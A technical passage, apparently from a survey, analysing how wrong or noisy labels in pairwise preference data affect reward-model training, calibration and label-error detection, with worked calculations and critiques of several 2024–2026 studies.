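Margin-dependent noise can scale all reward differences by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Suppose careful annotators always choose the response with the higher true reward, and slips follow the logistic noise model with skill β. The better response then receives a share σ(β·|true margin|) of the labels, and the network learns exactly β times the true margin. At β = 0.5, every reward difference is half its true size. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study this kind of noise under the name "ω-uncertain" labels, where ω is 1/β.

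Other noise curves can lead to inconsistent margins. Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have true rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Slips reverse 30% of the choices between A and B and between B and C, where the true margin is 0.4, and 20% of the choices between A and C, where it is 0.8. The labels then imply a margin of 0.16 for each of the first two pairs and 0.46 for A and C. A reward model cannot match all three, because its margin between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which would be 0.32.

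This conflict arises because, under Bradley-Terry, the probabilities for two of the pairs determine the third, a general rule that Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) state in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Here, two preferences of 54% imply one of 58%, but the labels show 61%. If each pair has the same number of labels, the loss is lowest at margins of about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.41. The model then overstates the two small differences in the labels and understates the large one. It still ranks the responses correctly, whereas the threshold noise described earlier can produce labels that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

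The same rule makes predictions sensitive to small errors in strong preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli consider a dataset in which A beats C with probability 0.99 and C beats B with probability 0.02. They compare two models that both learn 0.02 for the second pair, but learn 0.9999 and 0.9801 for the first. By their formula, the probability that A beats B is 0.995 in the first model (the paper prints 0.96) and 0.50 in the second. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.52 changes the margin by only 0.08, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.9999 changes it by more than 5. A few wrong labels on clear pairs can therefore change predictions for pairs that the dataset never contained, including close ones.

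Each response appears in so few comparisons that three labels rarely conflict as directly as in these examples. Instead, labels conflict across similar responses to similar prompts, because the network scores them all with the same parameters.

### How a network comes to fit wrong labels

The calculation for unlimited data assumes many labels for each pair, or at least for each group of pairs that the network cannot tell apart. If seven of ten labels favour the first response, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, because a larger margin would raise the loss on the three opposing labels by more than it lowered the loss on the seven. With a single label, the margin can grow without limit, because the loss keeps falling but never reaches zero. It is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

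If a network already ranks every training pair as its label does, doubling all the rewards lowers the loss on every pair. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for models that learn from graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", along with the thresholds between grades. Once all predicted margins fall between the right thresholds, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it. The paper adds a penalty on large thresholds to stop the growth. The growth also slows during training, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin shrinks as the model fits a label better. At a margin of 5, the gradient is less than 1% of its maximum.

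A network usually learns patterns that many pairs share before it learns exceptions. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, the better response answers the question and the other doesn't, but 200 of the pairs are labeled wrong. The predicted margin of each pair is the sum of a shared weight, for answering the question, and a private weight, for details found only in that pair. All weights start at zero, where each label contributes a gradient of size one half. On the shared weight, 800 labels contribute in one direction and 200 in the other, so the net gradient is 300. Each private weight gets a gradient of only one half, so it initially moves 600 times more slowly.

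The shared weight levels off near 1.39, where the model predicts an 80% chance that the better response wins. At that point, each wrong label pulls on its private weight with a strength of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for each correct label. If training continues, the private weights of the mislabelled pairs grow fastest, until the model has memorised each wrong label.

Near the boundary, this second stage takes very little time. If shared patterns give a close pair a predicted margin of 0.16, the gradient of the loss with respect to that margin has magnitude 0.54 for a wrong label and 0.46 for a correct one. A private weight just above 0.16 in the wrong direction reverses the prediction. Wrong and correct labels also produce almost the same loss, so a high training loss does not reliably identify wrong labels on close pairs.

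Memorisation makes the network most overconfident on close pairs. Suppose it learns each training label with 99% confidence, and another annotator with the same flip probability then labels the pair independently. The new label agrees with the old one 58% of the time for the close pair, which has a 30% flip probability, and 96% of the time for the clear pair, which has a 2% flip probability. The model's confidence is therefore 41 percentage points too high on the close pair and 3 points too high on the clear one. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about automatic relabelling, where a definite label on an example with an estimated probability of 0.51 hides how uncertain the estimate was.

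Afsharrad and colleagues found confident errors in a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, which they trained on HelpSteer2, starting from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and tested on RewardBench. The model ranked 433 pairs incorrectly, with an average margin of 3.8, which corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong response. The largest margins were about 20. A version trained on graded labels made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5 and no margin above 2.5.

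Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the smaller margins as better calibration, but some of the reduction may come from a difference in scale, because the penalty on large thresholds also discourages large rewards. A margin of 2.5 could be large for one model and ordinary for the other. The comparison would be easier to interpret if they divided the margin of each error by the model's typical margin on correct answers. The Bradley-Terry model does make confident mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show how many of them came from wrong training labels.

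The graded model also fitted its training labels much better than new ones. In a run of five passes over HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade for 60% of the 8,677 training pairs but only 30% of the 448 test pairs. Such a gap is typical of memorisation, though a model can miss the exact grade by misjudging the strength of a preference and still choose the right response.

Researchers studied input-dependent noise in ordinary classification before they studied it in reward models. In 2017, Cheng and colleagues argued that this noise had received little attention even though it was more realistic than uniform noise, since poor-quality examples are easier to mislabel. Marks and colleagues' later tests on images examined how easy errors near a class boundary are to detect, not how much they reduce accuracy.

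### What theory says about close pairs

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, analyse how much clear preferences help. They measure success by regret, the true reward lost on average by choosing the response that the learned model scores highest. Their main assumption limits how often the best response only narrowly beats an alternative. For any t below one half, the share of prompts on which its winning probability is at most ½ + t must be no larger than

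c · t^(α / (1 − α))

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the share of close contests shrinks in proportion to t. As α approaches 1, close contests become extremely rare, and as it approaches 0, the assumption no longer restricts anything. If E is the average squared error of the learned rewards, the regret is at most a constant times

E^(1 / (3 − 2α))

Without the assumption, the exponent is 1/3, so for an error of 0.001 the bound on the regret is 0.1, ignoring constants. With the assumption, the bound is 0.03 at α = 0.5 and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1. When the best response has a clearly higher reward than the others, small errors in the rewards seldom change which response ranks first.

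Luo and colleagues then work out how quickly E shrinks as a neural network receives more comparisons. The rate depends on the number of input dimensions and the smoothness of the true reward. With ten dimensions and a smoothness of 2 (roughly, a reward with well-behaved first and second derivatives), halving the guaranteed regret takes about 2 million times as much data without the assumption, 16,000 times as much at α = 0.5, and 128 times as much when α is close to 1. The guarantee therefore depends strongly on the share of close contests, though it covers the worst case and real networks may need far less data.

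The theorem shows that the same error E in the learned rewards leads to fewer wrong choices when close pairs are rare. It does not prove that close pairs damage training. A dataset could contain many close pairs with perfectly accurate labels and still have a weak guarantee. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses also loses little true reward, and the limit on regret reflects this.

Luo and colleagues also simulated ambiguous labels. Each artificial prompt had ten random numbers and two possible responses, with a true margin that varied in waves between −4 and 4. They trained a network with four layers of 64 units on 16,384 comparisons, after replacing the true preference probability in 10% to 80% of them with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. They then tested the network on clean data. As the share of altered pairs grew, regret rose and varied more across repeated runs. They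 see this as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs. The result also fits evidence from ensembles that pairs with weak preferences can harm reward models.

However, the simulation is less specific to close pairs than it seems. A random number between 0.4 and 0.6 averages one half, so if the altered pairs were chosen at random, their labels are coin tosses, and replacing 80% of the probabilities has exactly the same effect as uniform noise with ρ = 40%. Many of the altered pairs have a large true margin, and their labels are useless only because the experimenters changed the probabilities. The label of a genuinely close pair, such as one with a true probability of 0.55, carries a little correct information about a small difference. The results show that meaningless labels raise regret, but they don't show the effect of genuinely close pairs.

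### Uniform and logistic noise side by side

Im and Li compare uniform flips with logistic noise. They study direct preference optimisation and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. None of the three uses a separate reward model, but the policy's probabilities define an implicit reward, so each pair still has a margin. Their analysis covers early training, before the loss has fallen far, when shared patterns dominate and the network has had little time to memorise individual labels.

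The theory describes two groups of prompts that call for opposite answers, represented as two clusters of points on a high-dimensional sphere. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the error rate on new prompts stays close to zero for any uniform flip probability up to

½ − O(((2 + γ) / γ) · √(log N / N))

where N is the number of training examples and γ measures how compact the clusters are. With more data, the tolerable noise moves closer to one half. For loose clusters, the number of examples has to grow at least in proportion to 1 / (γ²(1 − 2ρ)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor 1 / (1 − 2ρ)² is the same one that raised the number of labels for a single close pair from 67 to 430.

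This was tested by training Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, each about one behaviour. The model's average internal representations of positive and negative examples were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 units apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy held up to higher noise levels on the first dataset, while on the second it soon began to fall steadily. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the examples better and was more robust to noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and was less robust. The amount of noise a dataset can tolerate therefore depends partly on the model trained on it.

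Uniform and logistic noise produced similar trends, both in the theory and in these experiments, but the set-up makes this result likely. In a compact cluster in thousands of dimensions, nearly all the points have about the same margin, so a flip probability that depends on the margin is almost constant. Im and Li can therefore replace the logistic noise with a single matched rate, with only a tiny correction. Preference datasets that mix near-ties with obvious choices don't have this property, so the position of the errors may matter more in them.

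They also expect their theorem to hold if each example has its own flip probability, with the average replacing ρ. That may work for two compact groups, but the average can be low even when most labels in one region are wrong. Suppose a short response is slightly better in a tenth of the dataset's pairs, and annotators mislabel 79% of those pairs and 2% of the rest. The average is under 10%, yet a network with unlimited data would learn to prefer the longer response in the pairs where the short one is slightly better.

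### Random flips in four preference datasets

The best-known evidence that reward models tolerate noise comes from Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They used HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the synthetic dataset UltraFeedback, and LMSYS, which contains human votes from a public chatbot arena. In each dataset, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs, so the noise was uniform. They then trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

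Shen and colleagues report that accuracy was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, but their own figures show less robustness than that. The table gives the percentage of its peak accuracy that each model retained with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat | TinyLlama-1B | OPT-350m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.9% | 92.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 84.9% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
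| UltraFeedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| LMSYS | 94.6% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 94.9% |

Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak understates the loss, because guessing already gives 50%. If the peak were 70%, a model that kept 95% of it would be 66.5% accurate and retain about four fifths of its advantage over guessing. A model that kept 78.9% would be about 55% accurate and retain about a quarter of that advantage. The models are fairly robust in most combinations, but Llama2-7B's accuracy clearly suffers on HH-RLHF.

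Redundant data can explain much of the robustness, but not all of it. At ρ = 0.3, the factor (1 − 2ρ)² is 0.16, so labels on close pairs carry about as much information as 16% of those labels would without flips. Shen and colleagues found that HH-RLHF needed only 10% to 25% of its data to reach 95% of its full accuracy, depending on the model. PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half, and it lost more accuracy to the flips than UltraFeedback and LMSYS did with every starting model. But HH-RLHF lost even more than PKU-SafeRLHF in three of the four cases, despite needing a smaller share of its data.

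The flips also moved the predicted probabilities towards one half, as the formula for p′ implies. With 30% of the labels flipped, a clean probability of 0.95 becomes 0.68. Predictions moved faster for models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the others, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more noise to begin with. If 20% of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would multiply the original distance from one half by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the same as uniform noise of 38%. However, HH-RLHF also has many more pairs with similar responses than UltraFeedback. If these pairs have smaller true margins, their probabilities would start closer to one half even without wrong labels.

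Wrong labels also appeared to improve calibration. For reward models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the expected calibration error fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped. The model trained without added noise was too confident on the benchmark, and the flips lowered its confidence without changing most of its choices. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell the better response in a pair from the worse one. Their test includes each pair in both orders, so a model that gave every response a 50% chance of being preferred would have an error of zero.

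We can infer little about margin-dependent noise from these results. Random flips affect clear and close pairs equally often and pull all predictions towards one half. Errors near the boundary would barely change most predictions on clear pairs, so overall confidence would fall less and the calibration error might not improve. In the earlier table, the clear pair's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.81 under uniform noise but only to 0.93 under margin-dependent noise.

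Average accuracy could also hide damage near the boundary, because clear pairs may account for most of the correct answers. The harder parts of RewardBench might have revealed this damage, but most of the models did too poorly on the "Chat Hard" and "Reasoning" categories for the flips to make a measurable difference. The zero-noise condition doesn't solve the problem either, because it used the original labels, including any errors the annotators had made on close pairs.

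### Corrupting the strength of a preference

With graded labels, an annotator can choose the right response but misjudge how much better it is, which is a milder error. HelpSteer2 grades run from −3 to 3, where the sign shows the preferred response and 0 means a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues added either "shift" or "random" noise to these grades and trained the graded reward model on the noisy labels. Shift noise moved a label up or down by one step, with equal probability. Random noise replaced it with any of the seven grades. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench and accuracy on its Chat Hard category. The model trained without added noise scored 84.3% on average and 72.8% on Chat Hard.

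| Share of labels corrupted | Shift: average | Shift: Chat Hard | Random: average | Random: Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 72.8% | 75.7% | 63.6% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.6% | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 69.3% | 53.2% | 44.1% |

The model performed as well with every label shifted as with none, but a shift never reverses a preference. A slight preference (1) becomes a tie (0) or a stronger preference (2), a label of 3 becomes 2 or stays at 3, and a tie can become a slight preference for either response. Upward and downward shifts are equally common, so they also tend to cancel across similar pairs.

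Replacing a label with a random grade doesn't always reverse the preference, because three of the seven grades favour the other response and one is a tie. Corrupting 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences, and corrupting 75% reverses about 32%, close to the 30% flip rate that Shen and colleagues used. At 75% corruption, the model kept 86% of the RewardBench accuracy it had with clean labels, within the range that Shen and colleagues reported for ordinary flips on their own evaluation sets.

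In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with clean data to 80.4% at 25% random corruption, which means about a quarter more errors. The fall may be partly chance, since the results under shift noise varied by almost 4 points without following the corruption rate. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, average accuracy was 65.5% with the noise and 65.4% without. They write that performance at 25% random corruption matches the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench.

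Random noise reduced accuracy most on difficult comparisons. With half of the labels corrupted, accuracy fell by 2 points on safety questions, 5 on ordinary chat, 9 on Chat Hard and 19 on reasoning. This fits the calculation that close pairs need many more labels to overcome the same flip probability, though the categories also differ in subject matter and in how well HelpSteer2 covers them. An annotator who often reverses slight preferences but rarely strong ones would add even more errors to the comparisons that are already hardest to learn. Neither form of corruption reproduces this pattern, because shift noise reverses no preferences and random noise reverses slight and strong ones at the same rate.

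## Calibration of reward models and what it reveals about the labels

Two studies from 2026 measured the calibration of reward models on public benchmarks whose labels were chosen to contain few mistakes. Most training sets don't have such labels, so a gap between a model's confidence and its agreement with the labels can come from the model or from the annotators.

### Two benchmark measurements

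*Calibrated Preference Learning* tested Bradley-Terry reward models from the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2. Each prompt comes with four responses, and the benchmark counts exactly one as correct. The paper left out the "Ties" category, where several responses can be correct. It converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

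P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

(The paper writes r_i instead of e^(r_i), which is correct only if r already stands for the exponentiated score.) Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the paper then pools all four probabilities from every prompt into ten bins of equal width.

Calibration and accuracy were most strongly linked in the benchmark's Safety and Focus categories (Focus tests whether a response stays on topic), and most weakly linked in mathematics and following precise instructions. The paper suggests that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because one small slip makes an answer completely wrong.

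Part of the link between calibration and accuracy follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model always gives its top-ranked response a probability close to 1, and that response is correct for a share A of the prompts. The model's ECE is then (1 − A)/2, or 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. Ranking very confident models by calibration therefore gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces a reward model's single score with a distribution. A language model rates a response from 1 to 9, and the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits form the distribution. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. If A's rating is 7 or 8 with equal probability and B's is 6 or 7, A wins 75% of the time and the two tie 25% of the time. A second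 version also trains on responses labelled good, normal or bad, and learns to move each response's probability into the matching third of the scale.

| Model on RewardBench | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B (baseline) | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Ordinal model | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The new method's fall from 26.72% to 5.18% is probably not measured against an ordinary reward model, because the paper labels the baseline with the name of the underlying language model and elsewhere calls its Bradley-Terry model BTRM-32B.

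The study also grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good and checked them against labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The last model in the table had an advantage on this test because it had trained on labels for the same three groups. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model chooses the better response in a pair, it scored 88.9%, slightly below the 91.3% of the version without quality labels.

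If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. On that assumption, average confidence was 96.3% for the baseline, 91.7% for the ordinal model and 96.1% for the version with quality labels. The last of these, the best model, would have been about as confident as the baseline and right more often.

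### What the probabilities should match

Both benchmarks use verified or agreed answers as the truth. The same model can get a different result when it is compared with other targets. If 60% of careful annotators prefer response A on a group of pairs, and slips reverse 20% of the recorded choices, A receives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the labels. The table shows how a model that gives A a probability of 60% would do on three tests.

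| Labels in the test | Share favouring A | Result for a prediction of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded label per pair | 56% | Overconfident by 4 points |
| Votes of careful annotators | 60% | Calibrated |
| Majority of a large, careful panel | 100% | Underconfident by 40 points |

With enough recorded labels, a network learns the 56%, including the annotators' slips, and its calibration error on new labels from the same annotators is zero. Good calibration on held-out data from the same source is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. Calibration error can even fall as the labels get worse, as it did when Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random.

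Majority labels don't record how annotators' votes were split, so a model calibrated to them should be equally certain about a pair that split annotators 60–40 and one that split them 95–5. Its confidence therefore no longer shows which pairs are ambiguous. RewardBench 2 rewards this kind of certainty because it has one correct answer per prompt. Such certainty makes sense for arithmetic but would be misleading for a matter of taste, such as the choice between a gold and a silver necklace.

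### Matching split votes

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward functions to match how annotators split between two responses. The collection is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of functions that score a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The error is the squared difference between the two shares.

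One deterministic reward function casts one vote, so its share is always 0% or 100%. If a share p of annotators prefers the first response, its squared error is at least

min(p², (1 − p)²)

When annotators split 60–40, the error of a single function is at least 0.4², or 0.16, which it reaches by ranking the majority's choice higher. In MultiPref, the average majority contains 63% of the annotators, so the average error is at least 0.37², or about 0.14. In HelpSteer2, the average majority is 74%, so the average error is at least 0.26², or about 0.07.

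A small collection can do much better. If the functions copy k annotators drawn at random, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With eight functions, the error is at most about 0.03. Halpern and colleagues prove a general version, in which the number of functions needed for a target error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. But finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard, even when the exact vote shares are known.

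They therefore built their ensemble one model at a time, starting from Llama-3-8B. The first reward model learned the vote shares. Each later model learned the remaining difference between the votes and the ensemble's prediction, after which they adjusted all the weights. If the ensemble predicted a 100% vote share for a response but only 60% of annotators had chosen it, the next model's target was −40%, so it learned to favour the other response.

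On all four datasets, two to four of these weak models together had a lower error on new prompts than any single deterministic function could reach. The improvement levelled off at about six models, and the experiment stopped at eight. Three of the datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries) contain human votes, while the votes in the fourth, PersonalLLM, come from model-based scores.

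The limit applies only because each function's vote goes entirely to one response. A Bradley-Terry model with a predicted margin of 0.41 gives the first response a probability of 60%, which matches a 60–40 split. Beating the limit therefore doesn't show that eight reward models represent votes better than the probabilities of one good Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that the tuned policy depends largely on how the rewards order the responses. This is true when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several samples, but in reinforcement learning the size of the margin matters too.

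A collection of reward functions can represent majority preferences that form a cycle, which a single Bradley-Terry model cannot. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. Three reward functions, one for each group, match all the vote shares.

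Vote shares can still include mistaken votes, and small panels add sampling error. With four votes on a 60–40 pair, even a perfect collection has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06 against the observed share. Pairwise calibration also treats every vote as a legitimate preference. It can identify pairs on which people disagree, but it cannot show whether a dissenting vote reflects taste or carelessness.

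### Reliability by predicted margin

A Bradley-Terry model's confidence is σ(|predicted margin|), so a reliability diagram already sorts pairs by their distance from the predicted boundary. However, its bin from 0.9 to 1.0 combines all margins above 2.2, so bins of equal width in the margin would be better for showing the whole range. The following account of how wrong labels would change such a diagram is a calculation, not an experimental result.

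Suppose the model's probability p for its preferred response equals the share of careful annotators who would choose it. If slips then reverse choices with probability ρ, agreement with the recorded labels drops below the model's confidence by

p − p′ = ρ(2p − 1)

The table compares a uniform slip rate of 15% with a slip rate that falls as the margin grows. With equal numbers of pairs at each margin, slips reverse 15% of choices overall in both cases.

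| Predicted margin | Confidence | Margin-dependent slip probability | Gap, uniform slips | Gap, margin-dependent slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 30% | 3.0 points | 5.9 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 20% | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 8% | 11.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2% | 13.6 points | 1.8 points |

The calibration gap keeps widening with the margin under uniform noise, but under margin-dependent noise it peaks at a moderate margin and then closes. Neither kind of noise produces a gap at a margin of zero, because reversing some choices in an even split leaves it even. The closest pairs can therefore look well calibrated even when they contain the most slips. Dividing each gap by 2p − 1 recovers the slip probability.

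Real reward models can only estimate what share of careful annotators would prefer each response, and their errors also lower their agreement with the labels. Some pairs have a small predicted margin because the responses are nearly equal, others because the model has missed a decisive detail. A developer could separate the model's errors from the annotators' by having experts relabel a sample of pairs from each bin and counting how often they contradict the recorded label. With 100 relabeled pairs per bin, an estimated label error rate of 30% has a standard error of less than 5 percentage points.

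Temperature scaling is a common remedy for overconfidence. It divides every predicted margin by the same number T, which the developer chooses to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labels. At T = 2, a margin of 3 becomes 1.5 and the probability falls from 95% to 82%. No margin changes sign, so accuracy stays the same. *WildReward* does the same with σ(a·margin + b), where T = 1/a and b adds a constant shift. A single temperature is the right correction if a model exaggerates all its margins by the same factor.

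With the slips in the table, the temperature T needed to match the recorded labels depends on the margin. Under margin-dependent noise, T falls from 2.5 at a margin of 0.4 to 1.8 at 1, 1.3 at 2 and 1.1 at 3. Under uniform noise, it rises from 1.4 to 2.0 as the margin grows. With equal numbers of pairs at each margin, the best single temperature for margin-dependent noise is 1.29, which leaves the model 4 to 5 points overconfident at the two smallest margins and 2 points underconfident at the largest.

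A more flexible correction, such as a separate temperature for each bin, could remove these gaps. But it would calibrate the model to the recorded labels, including the mistaken ones, so it would lower a correct probability of 60% to 54% on the closest pairs. This recalibration improves predictions of new labels but doesn't correct any wrong ones.

### Confident learning and its estimates for five datasets

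Confident learning uses predicted probabilities to identify individual labels that are likely to be wrong. Northcutt and colleagues published the method in 2021, and it is the basis of the Cleanlab software that Pan and colleagues applied to preference data. The method first splits the dataset into, say, five parts. A model trains on four of them and predicts the labels in the fifth, and this repeats with a different part held out each time, until every example has a probability from a model that wasn't trained on it. Otherwise, a network that had memorised a wrong label could assign that label a high probability, and the error would go undetected.

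The method then sets the threshold for each class to the average probability of that class among the examples with that label. An example counts as a confident member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, it counts only toward the class with the highest probability. The method flags the label if the example is a confident member of a different class. In the invented example below, the threshold is 0.59 for "good" and 0.60 for "bad".

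| Label | Probability of "good" | Confident class | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | Good | No |
| Good | 0.80 | Good | No |
| Good | 0.45 | None | No |
| Good | 0.20 | Bad | Yes |
| Bad | 0.80 | Good | Yes |
| Bad | 0.40 | Bad | No |
| Bad | 0.30 | Bad | No |
| Bad | 0.10 | Bad | No |

The third response is not flagged, although the model slightly favours "bad", because 0.55 is below the threshold for that class. Class thresholds also compensate for a model that gives one class high probabilities everywhere. But they do not vary with distance from the decision boundary, which is a serious weakness if most errors occur on close pairs.

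The earlier dataset has 1,000 pairs at a true margin of 0.2, 3,000 at 1 and 6,000 at 3, and logistic noise with β = 1 produces 1,542 wrong labels. Even if the model predicts the probability of every label perfectly, only pairs with a margin of 3 can reach the threshold, which is 0.78 (a margin of 1.26). The method flags 285 labels, all of them wrong, and misses the other 1,257 wrong labels. It estimates the noise rate at 2.8%, when the actual rate is 15%. Scaling up from the pairs that reach a threshold to the whole dataset raises the estimate only to 4.7%.

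Pan and colleagues report the following results.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Examples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

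The last two figures may reflect the predictor more than the labels, partly because both datasets record comparisons but Pan and colleagues score single responses. The 321,600 examples from HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, which suggests that each comparison supplied one "good" response and one "bad" one.

Under this conversion, the method flags many examples even if every comparison is correct. Suppose the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same population, and the predictor knows their exact rewards. A response that is better than 80% of the population still loses 20% of its comparisons, because it is sometimes paired with a better one. Both thresholds are then two thirds, so the method flags every response from the top third that lost and every response from the bottom third that won. Together these make up one example in nine.

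A poor predictor raises the estimated share of wrong labels. If its probabilities vary at random around 0.5, both thresholds are about 0.5, and the method flags half of all examples regardless of label quality. Estimates from 11% to 50% are therefore possible even if every label is correct, and the estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP both fall within this range. SHP's 47.77% is close to the result for a predictor that has learned nothing. Very noisy labels could also have prevented the predictor from learning, so SHP may still have many wrong labels. Running the method on whole comparisons and having experts check a sample of the flagged examples would help to separate the two explanations.

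The low figures for the other datasets need the same caution. Their labels come from ratings of each response, which are easier to predict than the outcome of a comparison with a response the predictor doesn't see. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and if it consistently overrates long answers, the predictor learns this bias and flags the labels that depart from it. In HelpSteer, the errors and R² values that Pan and colleagues report for their reward models imply that about 10% of the test examples belong to the smaller class. A predictor that always chose the larger class would agree with about 90% of the labels, so there is less room for disagreement than with an even split.

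These estimates also affect training, because Pan and colleagues' method keeps a share of the data equal to one minus the estimated noise. On SHP, it would exclude nearly half of the examples, possibly because the predictor was weak.

### The probability that one label is wrong

A threshold gives a yes or no answer, but Bayes' rule gives a probability. Let q be the belief, before seeing the label, that the assigned answer is the true one. There are two ways to receive this label. Either the answer is true and the annotator recorded it correctly, with probability (1 − ρ)q, or the other answer is true and the annotator made an error, with probability ρ(1 − q). The probability that the label is wrong is the second as a share of the total:

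P(wrong) = ρ(1 − q) / ((1 − ρ)q + ρ(1 − q))

When q = 0.5, the probability that the label is wrong is ρ, so the prediction adds no information beyond the general error rate. When q = 0.02 and ρ = 0.05, the probability is 0.049 / 0.068, or about 0.72. A label is more likely wrong than right whenever q is smaller than ρ. This requires a predicted margin against the label of at least 2.9 if the error rate is 5%, but only 0.85 if it is 30%.

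Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, define a confidence score as the probability that an assigned label is correct. They suggest that when a neural network has labelled the dataset, these scores could come directly from the network's output, since a class with a probability of 0.9 should be correct nine times out of ten. This holds only if the network is calibrated against the true labels.

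Calibration matters just as much when a reward model supplies q. Suppose the model gives the assigned answer a probability of 2%, but all its margins are twice as large as they should be. The correct value of q is then 12.5%, and the probability of a wrong label is 27% instead of 72%. A model calibrated to the recorded labels leads to an estimate that is too low. In the original example it would output 6.8%, the denominator of the formula, because its output already accounts for the annotators' errors. Using 0.068 as q counts these errors twice and gives 42% instead of 72%.

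The definition of q also has to match the definition of a wrong label. Xu and colleagues count a label as wrong only if it results from a slip, so q should be the probability that a careful annotator would choose the assigned answer. If 31% of careful annotators prefer the short answer about the necklace, and slips reverse 10% of choices, then 20% of the labels favouring that answer are slips (0.069 / 0.348). The other 80% reflect a real minority preference.

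Using an average error rate can also rank suspect labels in the wrong order. The table uses the close and clear pairs from the earlier calculation, each with a label that contradicts the prediction. The flip probability is 30% for the close pair and 2% for the clear pair, an average of 16%. The value of q comes directly from the predicted margin.

| Pair | Predicted margin against the label | P(wrong) with the pair's own flip probability | P(wrong) with 16% for both |
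|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.4 | 39% | 22% |
| Clear | 3 | 29% | 79% |

A developer who used the average rate would discard the label on the clear pair and keep the one on the close pair, even though the close pair's label is more likely to be wrong. To rank the two labels correctly, the developer needs to estimate how the flip probability changes with the margin.

Given the correct flip probability ρ, a reward model can be used to estimate what fraction of labels near the decision boundary are wrong, but its predictions barely help identify which ones. If ρ is 30% and the predicted margin is 0.1, a label that agrees with the prediction has a 28% chance of being wrong, and one that contradicts it has a 32% chance.

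## Entropy, loss and training history as signs of a wrong label

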